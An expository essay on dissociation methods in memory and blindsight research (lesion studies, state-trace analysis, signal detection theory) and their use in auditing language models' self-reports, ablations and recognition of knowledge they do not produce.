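The argument from these results to separate memory systems needs four premises:

1. The patients' sorting is normal, and not just slightly impaired.
2. Recognition does not simply demand more of the same memory than sorting does.
3. The damage took something away and left the rest working as before, so the patients did not find a new way to sort.
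4. Before the damage, the patients' brains were organised like other people's.

If all four are true, sorting does not depend on whatever the damage destroyed.

It is harder to tell whether the patients' sorting was normal than the table suggests. They scored 1.7 percentage points below the controls. Suppose everyone within a group was equally accurate. With 32 answers per person, the standard error of the difference is then

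$$\sqrt{\frac{0.59 \times 0.41}{11 \times 32} + \frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{18 \times 32}} \approx 0.033,$$

or 3.3 points. A 95% interval around the observed difference therefore includes a real deficit of up to eight points, and the controls were only 11 points better than guessing. On this experiment alone, the patients could have lost more than half of the controls' advantage. The 1992 result makes so large a loss less likely, but all 11 patients had taken part in earlier grammar studies at the same laboratory, so the results aren't independent.

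Critics most often attack the premise about how much each task demands. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk normally but not run. Walking uses the knee too, but running puts more strain on it. Recognition may likewise demand more of memory than sorting does.

Psychologists answer this objection by looking for a patient with the opposite problem. If one patient can do A but not B, and another can do B but not A, then B can't simply be the harder task. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) gives an example from reading. Patient K.T. could read every regular and invented word on the test, but only 47% of words with irregular spellings. Patient W.B. could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many psychologists inferred that the brain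 has one route for applying spelling rules and another for looking up whole words.

Researchers have looked for a similar double dissociation in memory. Knowlton, Squire and Gluck, in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, had people predict one of two outcomes from cues that were right only some of the time. Amnesic patients and controls improved at the same rate, from 50% correct to about 65%. Patients with Parkinson's disease failed to learn a task of this kind but remembered the training session well, the opposite of the pattern in amnesic patients. However, *Learning strategies in amnesia* (2008) found that amnesic patients had good explicit knowledge of how such a task was structured. If so, the amnesic half of the double dissociation is in doubt.

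Even on a favourable reading, these patients don't show that implicit learning is a separate system. In *The neural basis of implicit learning and memory*, Paul Reber (2013; not Arthur Reber, who ran the letter-string experiments) points out that nobody has found damage that abolishes all implicit learning and spares conscious memory. He accepts that the medial temporal lobe supports a specialised memory system, but he thinks implicit learning is what happens when circuits throughout the brain adjust to experience, in which case no single injury could remove it.

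### A single weakened memory

Kinder and Shanks (2001), in *Amnesia and the declarative/nondeclarative distinction*, reproduced the amnesic pattern with a single memory system. They trained a neural network on letter strings and simulated amnesia by lowering its learning rate, which is how much the network's connections change after each example. The weakened network sorted about as well as the normal one but recognised the training strings less well. Their model treats sorting and recognition as the same operation applied to different strings, and their two experiments with people supported this assumption. They concluded that amnesia weakens memory in general rather than removing one kind of memory.

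A general weakness in learning could leave one test almost unaffected. A string from the grammar shares most of its features with many other strings, so even a slow learner meets those features repeatedly. The details that distinguish one studied string from its neighbours come up much less often, and a slow learner may never pick them up.

Healthy people can show the same pattern when their memories are weak, even though they haven't lost a memory system. Nosofsky and Zaki (1998), in *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals*, weakened people's memories by delaying the tests. Their results closely matched those of an earlier study that compared amnesic patients with controls.

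Some evidence also counts against this account. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* (2012) points out that in complex tasks a learning rate can be too high as well as too low, so a good fit with a lower rate doesn't prove that amnesic patients learn slowly. Its own simpler test suggested that they learn quickly. Curtis tried to reproduce a range of findings on amnesia, both in healthy volunteers who had little time to study and in a different one-system model, where amnesia meant storing items less accurately. Both methods reproduced the gap between classification and recognition, but not a double dissociation between recognising words and identifying them from a brief flash. They only partly reproduced the findings from a task in which people complete the beginnings of words.

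A single weakened memory system therefore explains the letter-string results well, so they are poor evidence for two systems. It doesn't explain everything about amnesia, and the case for separate systems is stronger when it relies on findings that single-system models have failed to reproduce.

### Opposite deficits from one network

Double dissociations should be safer evidence for separate systems than single ones, since weakening a single memory system can't easily produce opposite deficits. But in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) produced opposite deficits by damaging a network that had no separate modules for reading abstract and concrete words. He was modelling patients with a reading disorder, including C.A.V., who read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, and P.W., who read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

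The network learned to map the spellings of 40 words to their meanings, and then to their sounds. It represented each meaning as a set of features, and concrete words had more features than abstract ones. A group of "clean-up" units corrected errors in the meaning. This worked better for words with many features, so concrete words relied more on the clean-up units, while abstract words relied more on the direct connections from spelling. When Plaut cut connections from the spelling units, the network mostly lost abstract words, and when he cut connections to the clean-up units, it mostly lost concrete words. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, so a psychologist would be wrong to infer an "abstract word module" from these deficits.

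Bullinaria replies that this is largely an argument about the word "module". The two places that Plaut damaged did contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so the double dissociation revealed a real division of labour, though not one between concrete and abstract words. Bullinaria also warns that small networks can give misleading results, because losing a single unit can wipe out some items and spare others roughly at random. In simulations by Bullinaria and Chater, double dissociations of this sort became single ones as the networks got larger.

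According to Malharin and colleagues, damage at either place in Plaut's network could occasionally produce either deficit. They repeated the experiment with a simpler network that had no clean-up units, only connections from spelling to meaning and connections among the meaning units. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random, which gave 100 simulated patients at each level of damage. After damage to the spelling connections, most patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units produced only the deficit for concrete words.

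They counted any difference, however small, between the two kinds of word as a deficit, so some of these double dissociations may be little more than noise. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, think the same may be true of human patients. In their simulations, the apparent double dissociations came from the two tails of a bell curve. Psychologists tend to write up the patients with the most striking deficits, and a reader who sees only those can't tell whether they come from two groups or from opposite ends of a single group.

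Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot work as a general rule for discovering how a mind is organised, and that psychologists have to judge each case alongside the other evidence. That seems right. A large, recurring double dissociation, such as the one between K.T. and W.B., needs explaining, but separate modules are only one possible explanation.

### State-trace analysis

Dunn and Kirsner made a related criticism in 1988 and proposed a stricter test. They argued that researchers should look at how scores on two tasks move together, rather than at whether a condition affects one task and spares the other. State-trace analysis, which Bamber had described in 1979, shows this relationship by plotting one score against the other.

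Suppose a single quantity $x$, such as the strength of memory, determines both scores. Sorting accuracy is $A = f(x)$ and recognition accuracy is $B = g(x)$, and both rise as $x$ rises. Then

$$B = g\left(f^{-1}(A)\right),$$

which also rises with $A$. Every group and every condition must therefore fall on one rising curve, whatever the shapes of $f$ and $g$. The tasks can differ in difficulty as much as they like. Here is a sketch with invented scores:

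```
Recognition
  80% |                             H
      |
  70% |                   D
      |
  60% |         P                         X
      |
  50% +---------+---------+---------+---------
     50%       55%       60%       65%
                      Sorting
```

H stands for healthy people tested immediately, D for healthy people tested after a delay, and P for amnesic patients. These three points lie on a rising curve, so one quantity could explain them all, even though recognition falls twice as fast as sorting. X is a hypothetical group that sorts better than D but recognises strings less well. No rising curve passes through both D and X, so at least two quantities are needed to explain all four groups.

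The amnesic patients sorted strings about as well as controls but recognised them less well. On a graph with sorting on the horizontal axis and recognition on the vertical, the patients would therefore sit almost directly below the controls. A very steep curve could pass through both points, because the sorting scores were imprecise. To settle the matter, researchers would need to test both groups after several amounts of study and see whether the patients' points fall on the controls' curve.

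The plot also shows the difference between weak and strong double dissociations. Suppose one patient scores 80% on task A and 70% on task B, and another scores 20% on A and 40% on B. Each does better on a different task, but the first patient beats the second on both, so different amounts of damage to a single system could explain the result. By contrast, P.W. read more concrete words than C.A.V. but fewer abstract words, and no single quantity can produce that pattern.

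But two quantities don't necessarily mean two systems. In Plaut's network, for example, the result depended on both the location and the amount of damage. State-trace analysis can show that a single quantity can't explain the results, but it can't identify the quantities involved or show that they belong to separate parts.

### Removing attention heads from language models

Evidence from patients is hard to interpret partly because researchers do not control the injuries. Of Knowlton and Squire's 11 patients, four had a disease caused by alcohol, and others had suffered a stroke, a penetrating wound or a loss of oxygen. The researchers could not test them before the damage, undo it, or give the same injury to someone else. Researchers can do all of these things with a neural network by ablation, which means switching off chosen parts, usually by setting their output to zero. They can then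 repeat the test with other parts switched off.

Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, used ablation to study repetition priming, the improvement in handling a word that comes from having met it recently. H.M.'s improvement at identifying words he had studied is an example. They tested 15 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Some were base models, trained mainly to predict text, and others were instruct models, which developers had trained further to follow instructions. The models classified words as living or nonliving, and each of 182 target words came up four times with other words in between. The researchers measured priming as the change, from the first appearance to a later one, in

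$$\log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{incorrect}).$$

All the base models showed strong priming, however many words came between repetitions. In most of the instruct models, priming was weaker and faded as the gap grew, and in two of them repetition made the correct answer less likely. Ren and Wang call the base models' behaviour automatic and the instruct models' behaviour controlled, psychologists' terms for effortless and deliberate processing in people.

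The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible for priming. Attention heads bring in information from earlier in the text. The researchers ranked them by how well each head's attention to a word's earlier appearances predicted priming, then switched off the top ten. As a control, they switched off ten randomly chosen heads instead.

| Model | Priming when intact | Share left without the top ten heads | Share left without ten random heads |
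|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 base | 6.89 | 38% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 base | 5.52 | 33% | 94% |
| LLaMA3 instruct | 2.05 | 96% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 instruct | 2.31 | 93% | 97% |

For the base models, this is better evidence than any patient could provide, because the same model did the same task with and without the chosen heads, and removing ten heads at random had little effect. The chosen heads accounted for about two-thirds of the priming.

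The results for the instruct models are harder to interpret. Across these models, attention to earlier appearances barely predicted priming, so the heads ranked highest on that relationship may have had little to do with priming. Removing them would then make no difference, whatever mechanism the instruct models use. Ren and Wang have so far shown a single dissociation, and their case for two mechanisms would be stronger if they found heads whose removal stops priming in instruct models but not in base models.

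The task also probably doesn't measure the same thing in models as in people. The earlier words and the model's answers stayed in the prompt, so a model could copy its last answer. When the researchers replaced those answers with dots, priming in the base models fell to about 15% of its original size. Most of the effect therefore depended on having the old answers in view, whereas H.M. could not see his.

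### Models that report what they fail to use

Amnesic patients do better than their reports suggest, whereas the weakest models in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* did worse than theirs suggested. Each model played a game in which characters put objects into containers and walked in and out of a room. The model then learned which player would have to name a container's contents, and chose whether to tell someone something, ask someone, or pass. Telling and asking each carried a half-point penalty. The model should tell a teammate who had left before somebody swapped the contents, but pass if the teammate had seen everything.

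In one variant, the model got a list of what each player knew instead of the story. These are the average scores of the seven weakest models that were still available. Always choosing the same plausible action would score 50%.

| | Correct when asked | Correct action | Correct action with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the teammate know? | 86% | 44% | 52% |
| Does the model itself know? | 74% | 39% | 49% |

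The gap doesn't show that the models have separate stores for information they can report and information they can use. To act correctly, a model has to work out who knows what and then apply the rules about costs, teammates and turns, so acting may simply be harder than reporting. The results with the list support this explanation. Six of the seven models did not consistently improve even when they were given the list of relevant facts, so their difficulty lay at least partly in choosing an action.

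More capable models, by contrast, improved from 53% to 92% on the test of their own knowledge when they had the list, so they could choose the right action once they had the facts in a convenient form. All these scores come from models that had to answer immediately. When models could write out their reasoning first, even older ones did well at judging what a teammate knew. An auditor would therefore need to test a model in the mode people will use.

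### Whether a report and a decision share a computation

Psychologists have to judge from behaviour whether memory is one system or two. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) asked a similar question about a language model's decisions and its reports about those decisions, and looked for the answer inside the network.

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. Each character's preferences were defined by five hidden numerical weights. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a lot about the noise of a washing machine and less about its price. The training data showed only which option each character preferred. The researchers then inferred the weights the model was using from its choices, and separately asked it to state them.

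Early in training, the weights behind the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the characters' true weights but at only 0.25 with the weights it reported, so its knowledge of the preferences was largely implicit. Later the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, as the model learned to report its preferences although nobody had trained it to.

To find out what had changed, the researchers removed the training's effects one layer at a time. In the later model, the information about preferences was five or six layers earlier in the network. They suspected that reports improve when this information comes early enough for the network's existing question-answering machinery to use it. They tested this by training a smaller model that had failed to report accurately, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate. No psychologist could do an equivalent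 experiment, because it would require controlling where in the brain knowledge is stored.

The researchers then built 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on one new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every newly trained component contributed to decisions and to reports, then calculated how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. They also kept only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the effect.

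An auditor could in principle use this method without knowing whether a report was true, or even being able to read it. But the method can't yet show whether a particular model reports accurately. Scores among the accurate reporters had a standard deviation of 0.26, so one that fell one standard deviation below average would score 0.08, the same as a typical inaccurate reporter. The researchers also built all the accurate reporters on the later model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier model, so the 32 pairs share just two starting points. Some of the difference in similarity could come from other changes between those two models. To rule this out, they would need to repeat the work from many separately trained starting points.

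### What an ablation can establish

Ablation avoids most of the assumptions that patient studies have to make. A researcher compares the same network before and after ablation, so it doesn't matter whether that network was organised like others. The network can't learn a new strategy after the damage unless someone trains it further. The researcher can also test it on thousands of items, which makes a claim of normal performance much more precise, and can report every ablation instead of only the striking ones. If removing a component reliably changes a behaviour and removing random components does not, the component contributes to that behaviour in that model on those inputs.

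If removing a component from a network changes nothing, the intact network may still use that component, because another one may be doing the same job. If removal does impair performance, the cause may be that later layers receive combinations of signals that did not occur in training, rather than that the network has lost the information. A small ablation may also harm the harder of two tasks and spare the easier one even if both use the same parts. Researchers can check for this by removing progressively more of the network and plotting the two scores against each other.

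Removing ten attention heads from the lending model whose decisions vary with applicants' postcodes might stop it from reporting that it uses postcodes but leave its decisions unchanged. This would not be enough to show that its reports and decisions use separate parts of the network, because those heads may be necessary for answering any question about its decisions. The auditor should check whether the model can still answer equally difficult questions about the other factors it uses.

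The opposite ablation would be more informative. If the auditor finds components whose removal makes the decisions stop varying with postcodes, they can remove them and ask the model again whether postcodes matter. An accurate report should change along with the decisions. If the answer is still yes, the original answer may have been true only by coincidence, for instance because the training data included text saying that lenders often use postcodes.

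## Blindsight, response bias and forced choice

People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. They say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but they are often right when an experimenter makes them choose between two answers about something shown there. Weiskrantz, who named the condition, reports in *Blindsight revisited* (1996) that these patients say they are "just guessing". Most researchers believe they use visual information without being aware of it. A few think the patients see very poorly and are reluctant to call it seeing. The dispute is largely about what an experimenter can conclude when a patient says "no", so it matters for any subject that can answer "no" or "I don't know".

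### D.B. and G.Y.

Weiskrantz's first patient, D.B., had damage to the right visual cortex and reported seeing nothing on his left. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes the first experiments with him. The researchers flashed a light in his blind area and asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed it was. His eye movements matched the light's position only weakly, but he was much more accurate when he reached for it with a finger, especially if the target was large. He could also tell an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance. Much later, Trevethan and colleagues (2006), in *Can blindsight be superior to 'sighted-sight'?*, found that he could detect a stimulus with 8% contrast in his blind area, compared with 12% in his normal one.

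G.Y., the most studied blindsight patient, lost almost all of the primary visual cortex on the left side of his brain after a traffic accident when he was eight. Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, quotes him as saying "I've lost all the vision to my right" and recalling that as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. Yet in some experiments he judged the direction of a moving target to his right almost perfectly.

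In one of these experiments, Weiskrantz and colleagues gave G.Y. two pairs of keys. He used one pair to report which of two directions a spot had moved in, guessing if necessary, and the other to report whether he had any experience of it, however slight. As the researchers reduced the contrast, he reported an experience on far fewer trials but still judged the spot's direction accurately.

Only a minority of patients with this kind of damage show blindsight when tested, so the argument depends largely on a few people. Campion, Latto and Smith (1983), in *Is blindsight an effect of scattered light, spared cortex, and near-threshold vision?*, proposed more ordinary explanations. Light might scatter from the blind area into the normal one. However, patients could detect a light in the blind area but not on the eye's natural blind spot, and scattering would have helped them in both places. Some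 visual cortex might also have survived, as seems true of some patients, but scans and eye-tracking tests of G.Y. found none except a region that serves the centre of vision. The remaining explanation was that patients have weak vision and a high standard for reporting it.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well a subject can detect something from how ready the subject is to say so. Suppose an experimenter shows either a faint light or a blank screen and asks, "Was there a light?" The subject's evidence varies randomly from trial to trial, around zero on blank trials and around a higher average on light trials. The subject says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold called the response criterion.

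The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the subject's sensitivity, or $d'$ (pronounced "d prime"). An experimenter can calculate it from the hit rate $H$, which is the share of lights that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate $F$, which is the share of blanks that get a yes:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.84) \approx 1$ and $z(0.16) \approx -1$. Someone with no information says yes equally often to lights and blanks, which gives a $d'$ of zero however often that is. The formula assumes that the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread on both kinds of trial. The same two rates also show the subject's bias:

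$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

This is zero for a subject with no preference for either answer, and positive for one who leans towards no.

In a two-choice test, the light appears in one of two intervals and the subject has to say which. The subject can simply pick the interval with more evidence and doesn't need a criterion. The difference between the two amounts of evidence averages $d'$, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ because the variances of the two intervals add up. The probability of choosing correctly is therefore

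$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a given point.

Suppose a subject with a $d'$ of 1 says yes only when the evidence is more than two standard deviations above the average for blanks. That threshold is one standard deviation above the average for lights, so the subject says yes to 16% of lights and 2% of blanks. When forced to choose, the same subject is right $\Phi(0.71)$, or 76%, of the time.

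| Evidence required for a yes | Bias ($c$) | Yes to lights | Yes to blanks | Correct in two-choice test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 69% | 31% | 76% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 16% | 2% | 76% |
| 2.5 | 2 | 7% | 0.6% | 76% |

An experimenter who asked only whether there was a light would think the subject in the bottom row was almost blind. But with a criterion of 2, the subject still picks the right interval 73% of the time even when the evidence in both intervals is too weak for a yes. This resembles blindsight, but it needs only one source of evidence and a strict rule for saying yes.

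A strict rule can also be sensible. For this subject, a light is about 4.5 times as likely as a blank to produce evidence of exactly 2 ($e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$). If lights and blanks are equally common, a criterion of 2 is therefore best when a false alarm is about 4.5 times as bad as a missed light.

In 1898 Sidis found that people who said they saw only a faint blur could still guess better than chance which letter or digit it was, and he took this as evidence of perception outside awareness. In 1960, before the term "blindsight" existed, Eriksen argued that such reports might reflect people's response criteria instead of what they experienced, as *New methods, old questions* (2025) recounts.

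### Faint vision or unconscious vision

Phillips argues that blindsight is conscious vision, though severely degraded and unlike normal sight, and that patients deny seeing because they use a very strict criterion. Much of his evidence comes from Azzopardi and Cowey, who tested the patient G.Y. in 1998. G.Y.'s criterion, $c$, was about 2 when he had to say whether a target had appeared. It was about 0 when he had to choose between two intervals, and also when he was told to say yes if he saw a target and to guess if he didn't. For moving targets, his sensitivity was the same however they asked, so the change in his criterion was enough to explain the difference in his answers.

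The wording of the question also mattered. In a standard eye test, G.Y. denied seeing a bright light almost everywhere in his blind area. When Stoerig and Barth asked him in 2001 to report whether he was "aware" of the light instead of whether he had "seen" it, the blind area practically disappeared. Phillips thinks patients say no because their experience is too strange to count as seeing.

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that patients sometimes have an experience of some kind. But a vague sense that something happened can't explain how a patient tells a horizontal line from a vertical one. They suggest that patients may learn to notice side effects of a stimulus, such as their own eye movements, without knowing what the stimulus was. They also point to a patient in another study who reported awareness on more than half the trials in tasks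 where the patient performed no better than chance. The information criterion applies here too, because that patient's reports were poor evidence of the information needed for the task.

Their other main evidence comes from an experiment that made the task harder on G.Y.'s normal side until he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the normal side and 3% on the blind side, although he was equally willing to bet on his answers on both. A generally cautious person would have denied awareness more often on both sides.

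Phillips replies that equal accuracy does not mean equal experience. A colour-blind driver can tell from a traffic light's position that it means stop, and another driver can tell from its colour. G.Y. could likewise have reached the same score on each side from different experiences, and used a different criterion for each. If he could detect the targets equally well on both sides, the two criteria would need to differ by

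$$z(0.43) - z(0.03) \approx 1.7$$

standard deviations. This is less than the shift of about 2 that Azzopardi and Cowey measured when they changed the question, so the difference isn't too big for a criterion to explain. Michel and Lau doubt that anyone could keep two such different criteria in one experiment, because studies of normal observers have found that they are poor at setting separate criteria for separate locations.

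### When the two estimates of sensitivity disagree

A strict criterion makes a subject say yes less often, but it shouldn't lower $d'$. Azzopardi and Cowey used this in 1997 to test whether G.Y.'s criterion fully explained his blindsight. They estimated his $d'$ once from yes-or-no answers and once from two-choice answers, correcting for the factor of $\sqrt{2}$ between the two tasks. For normal observers the two estimates agreed. For G.Y., with stationary targets on his blind side, the two-choice estimate was significantly higher. He seemed to have information that he could use to choose between intervals but not to say whether a target was there.

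Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same gap in two monkeys after removing the visual cortex on one side. The monkeys earned juice by looking at a target. In two-choice trials, they looked at the correct one of two positions 94% and 92% of the time. In yes-or-no trials, they had to keep still if there was no target. When there was one, they looked at the correct position only 51% and 58% of the time, compared with the 88% and 85% the researchers had expected from the two-choice scores. With faint targets on the undamaged side, the monkeys did as well in the yes-or-no trials as expected from their two-choice scores.

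The researchers also varied how often a target appeared. The monkeys said yes more readily when targets were common, so the researchers could estimate sensitivity across a range of criteria. The gap remained, and on the damaged side the monkeys even leaned towards yes, so reluctance to say yes can't explain it.

An unstable criterion could be. If a subject's criterion drifts from trial to trial with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, yes-or-no answers make the sensitivity look like

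$$d'_{\text{apparent}} = \frac{d'}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2}}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, a true $d'$ of 1 is measured as 0.71. Two-choice answers are unaffected because they don't depend on a criterion. Azzopardi and Cowey suggested this explanation themselves in 2001, and found patterns consistent with it in the sequence of G.Y.'s answers. Phillips adopts it, and adds that other studies have found the $\sqrt{2}$ rule unreliable even for people with normal vision.

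Michel and Lau answer that the rule held for G.Y.'s normal side and for moving targets on his blind side, so its failure for stationary targets needs a specific explanation. They think his criterion was unstable because he didn't consciously see the stationary targets. Someone who sees a target can use that experience to decide when to say yes, whereas G.Y. had to invent a criterion and try to keep to it.

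They also distinguish two kinds of criterion. A response criterion determines what a person says, and rewards or instructions can change it. A perceptual criterion determines how strong a signal in the brain has to be before the person experiences anything. A shift in either has the same effect on $c$, so we can't tell from the answers alone which has changed. Some illusions suggest that the perceptual criterion can shift. For example, when a person hears two beeps during a single flash and seems to see two flashes, $c$ changes, but few people would say that only the person's report has changed. If G.Y. had a very high perceptual criterion, he could have been right to say he saw nothing.

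Phillips makes a good case that a strict criterion accounts for much of the contrast between what patients say and what they can do. It is less clear that the criterion affects only what they say. Either way, G.Y.'s "no" was a poor predictor of his forced-choice accuracy.

### People who say they noticed nothing

Healthy people also underreport what they have seen. In inattentional blindness, people who are busy with one task fail to notice something obvious, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through a basketball game. Researchers usually test for this by asking people whether they noticed anything unusual, and take a "no" to mean they saw nothing.

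Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, added questions that people had to answer even if they had noticed nothing. In the first of their five experiments, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared at one edge of the display for a fifth of a second. Of 374 people, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Sixty-eight of the 107 (64%) answered correctly ($d'$ = 0.51). In a larger experiment, 204 people said they were highly confident that nothing unusual had appeared, and they too did better than chance ($d'$ = 0.34).

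Each person could take part in only one such trial, because afterwards they would expect something to appear. The researchers therefore combined everyone's answers as if they came from a single subject. This makes it impossible to tell whether most people had a little information or a few had a lot.

To measure bias, the researchers also asked people who had been shown nothing extra whether they had noticed anything. In the last experiment, a coloured shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted bouncing squares. When there was a shape, 71% of people said they had noticed something, and when there wasn't, 7% did. From these rates,

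$$d' = 0.55 - (-1.45) \approx 2.0 \quad \text{and} \quad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.55 - 1.45) = 0.45.$$

People were therefore biased towards saying no, though much less than G.Y. Those who said they had noticed nothing did better than chance at judging the shape's form and colour, but with $d'$ values of only 0.23 and 0.12. An unbiased subject with that sensitivity would get about 55% and 52% right. They did no better than chance at judging which side the shape was on. This is convincing evidence that people know more than they report, but the extra knowledge was tiny.

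Answers to a question with two options can still be biased if the question concerns a single item. When Nartker and colleagues asked whether the extra line had been red or blue, 78% of the people who had been shown no line chose blue. Someone with this preference would seem very good at recognising blue lines and very bad at recognising red ones. The researchers corrected for this bias by treating one colour as the signal and the other as the blank, and calculating $d'$.

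They think the people who said they noticed nothing probably had some faint conscious experience of the line or shape, but they accept that unconscious processing could explain the results. Researchers who treat above-chance choices as the test of awareness will conclude that these people were aware, while those who rely on people's own reports will take the same choices as evidence of unconscious perception.

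### What 32 researchers agreed on

*Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025) lists ten recommendations for experiments on unconscious processing, from 32 researchers who held different theories of consciousness. The group adopted a recommendation only if at least two-thirds of its members supported it, and left nine issues open.

Most of them agreed that experimenters should ask people what they experienced and also give them a forced-choice test. The test question should meet the information criterion, which for the hidden digits described earlier means asking whether the digit was larger or smaller than five. Asking people to name the digit would be too hard and could make them seem unaware of information they had, while asking only whether something appeared could be too easy and make them seem aware of information they lacked.

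The group couldn't settle what to conclude when people deny seeing something and then choose correctly. Either they were aware of it and answered cautiously, or unconscious processing guided their choices. The researchers say there is currently "no definitive way to determine which of the two is correct". They recommend reporting the disagreement and stating the theory behind any interpretation. If a study uses only one kind of measure, they suggest calling the stimulus "subjectively invisible" or "objectively indiscriminable" to match that measure. An auditor could similarly write that a model "did not report" something or "could not pick it out", rather than that it "did not know".

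For reports of experience, 78% preferred a four-point scale that runs from "no experience" through "brief glimpse" and "almost clear" to "clear". Some of the others objected strongly. The scale gives people more options, but each person still has to decide how much experience counts as a glimpse, so the criterion problem remains.

### When a system answers "I don't know"

A model that answers "I don't know" may lack the knowledge, or it may have some knowledge but not enough to meet its criterion for answering. Training can move that criterion, as instructions did for G.Y. and the frequency of targets did for the monkeys. If a developer penalises a model heavily for false claims and only lightly for failing to answer, the model may learn to answer less often without losing any knowledge.

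Take the earlier example of a model whose developer has tried to remove its hazardous chemistry knowledge. An auditor shows it the names of 100 real compounds and 100 invented ones and asks of each, "Is this a real compound?" Here are some invented results:

| | Yes to real names | Yes to invented names | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69 | 31 | about 1 |
| After training, if only the criterion moved | 16 | 2 | about 1 |
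| After training, if the model lost the knowledge | 16 | 16 | 0 |

In both possible outcomes the model recognises only 16 real names, down from 69. An auditor who tested only real names couldn't tell whether the training had removed the knowledge or just made the model more cautious. The invented names serve as the blank trials. They have to look as plausible as the real ones, or the model could reject them by their spelling alone.

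This method fails if the model says "I don't know" to every name, because hit and false-alarm rates of zero contain no information about sensitivity. The model may also be declining because of the topic, however strong its evidence, in which case its answers don't reflect this kind of criterion. The auditor would then need a two-choice test that pairs each real name with an invented one and gives no option to decline.

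Training can also move the criterion the other way. If a developer rewards a model for attempting every question, the model may classify many more real compounds as real than before. If it also classifies many more invented ones as real, it may have learned nothing about chemistry.

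## Forced choice, cues and internal scores in language models

A multiple-choice question can bring out knowledge that a model doesn't state, but it also shows the model the right answer. The model may choose that answer because it fits the question best, even if it could never have produced the answer itself. To try to avoid this problem, some researchers give the model a small hint and see whether it can then produce the answer. Others score possible answers using the model's output probabilities or internal activations instead of its written response. Both methods reveal knowledge that ordinary questions miss, but how much they reveal depends heavily on the comparison used.

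### Words that models recognise but don't produce

Xia and colleagues modelled their experiment on the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people can't recall a word but would recognise it if they saw it. They collected 2,406 dictionary words (1,503 English and 903 Chinese) with their definitions. A language model reworded the definitions so that the models in the experiment couldn't just complete an entry they had seen in training. It also listed any other words that should count as correct.

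Four sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama 3.1 then tried to name the words. All six are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and they have 7 to 72 billion parameters. For each word, a model gave its most probable answer once and sampled 20 other answers from its probabilities. The researchers counted a failure only if none of the 21 answers was acceptable. A model that failed might still be able to produce the word. If it had a 10% chance of doing so on each sample, it would miss the word in all 20 samples about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$).

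The models failed to produce 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones, which the researchers had chosen to be harder. Each model then had to pick each word from four options, presented in four orders so that the right word appeared once in each position. The researchers counted a word as recognised if the model chose it in at least three orders, and as unrecognised if the model chose it in one or none. Among the words the models had failed to produce, recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

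For example, one definition described the belief that countries should run their foreign relations without consulting others. The largest Qwen model answered "isolationism" all 21 times, but when given options, it picked "unilateralism" in all four orderings of them.

### Choosing by elimination

The model could pick "unilateralism" just by seeing that the other three words fitted the definition less well. To measure how often this kind of inference could succeed, Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with a decoy, a real word that roughly fitted the definition but wasn't a correct answer. Four models consistently chose the decoy in 28% to 41% of cases. When the researchers put the right word back, the models chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. Even this difference probably overstates what the models knew. The right word fits the definition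 better than the decoy, so a model relying only on inference would also choose it more often.

The researchers also asked four models 300 questions about capital cities, chemical elements and the products of two-digit numbers. Three of the models could pick out most of the answers they had failed to produce. But a model can pick out the product of 47 and 83 without having stored it, by ruling out any option that doesn't end in 1.

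The ratio of recognised to unrecognised words also depends on how hard the recognition test is:

| What counts as recognising a word | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing it from the original options | 11.2 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |
| Choosing it when all the wrong options closely match the definition | 5.7 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
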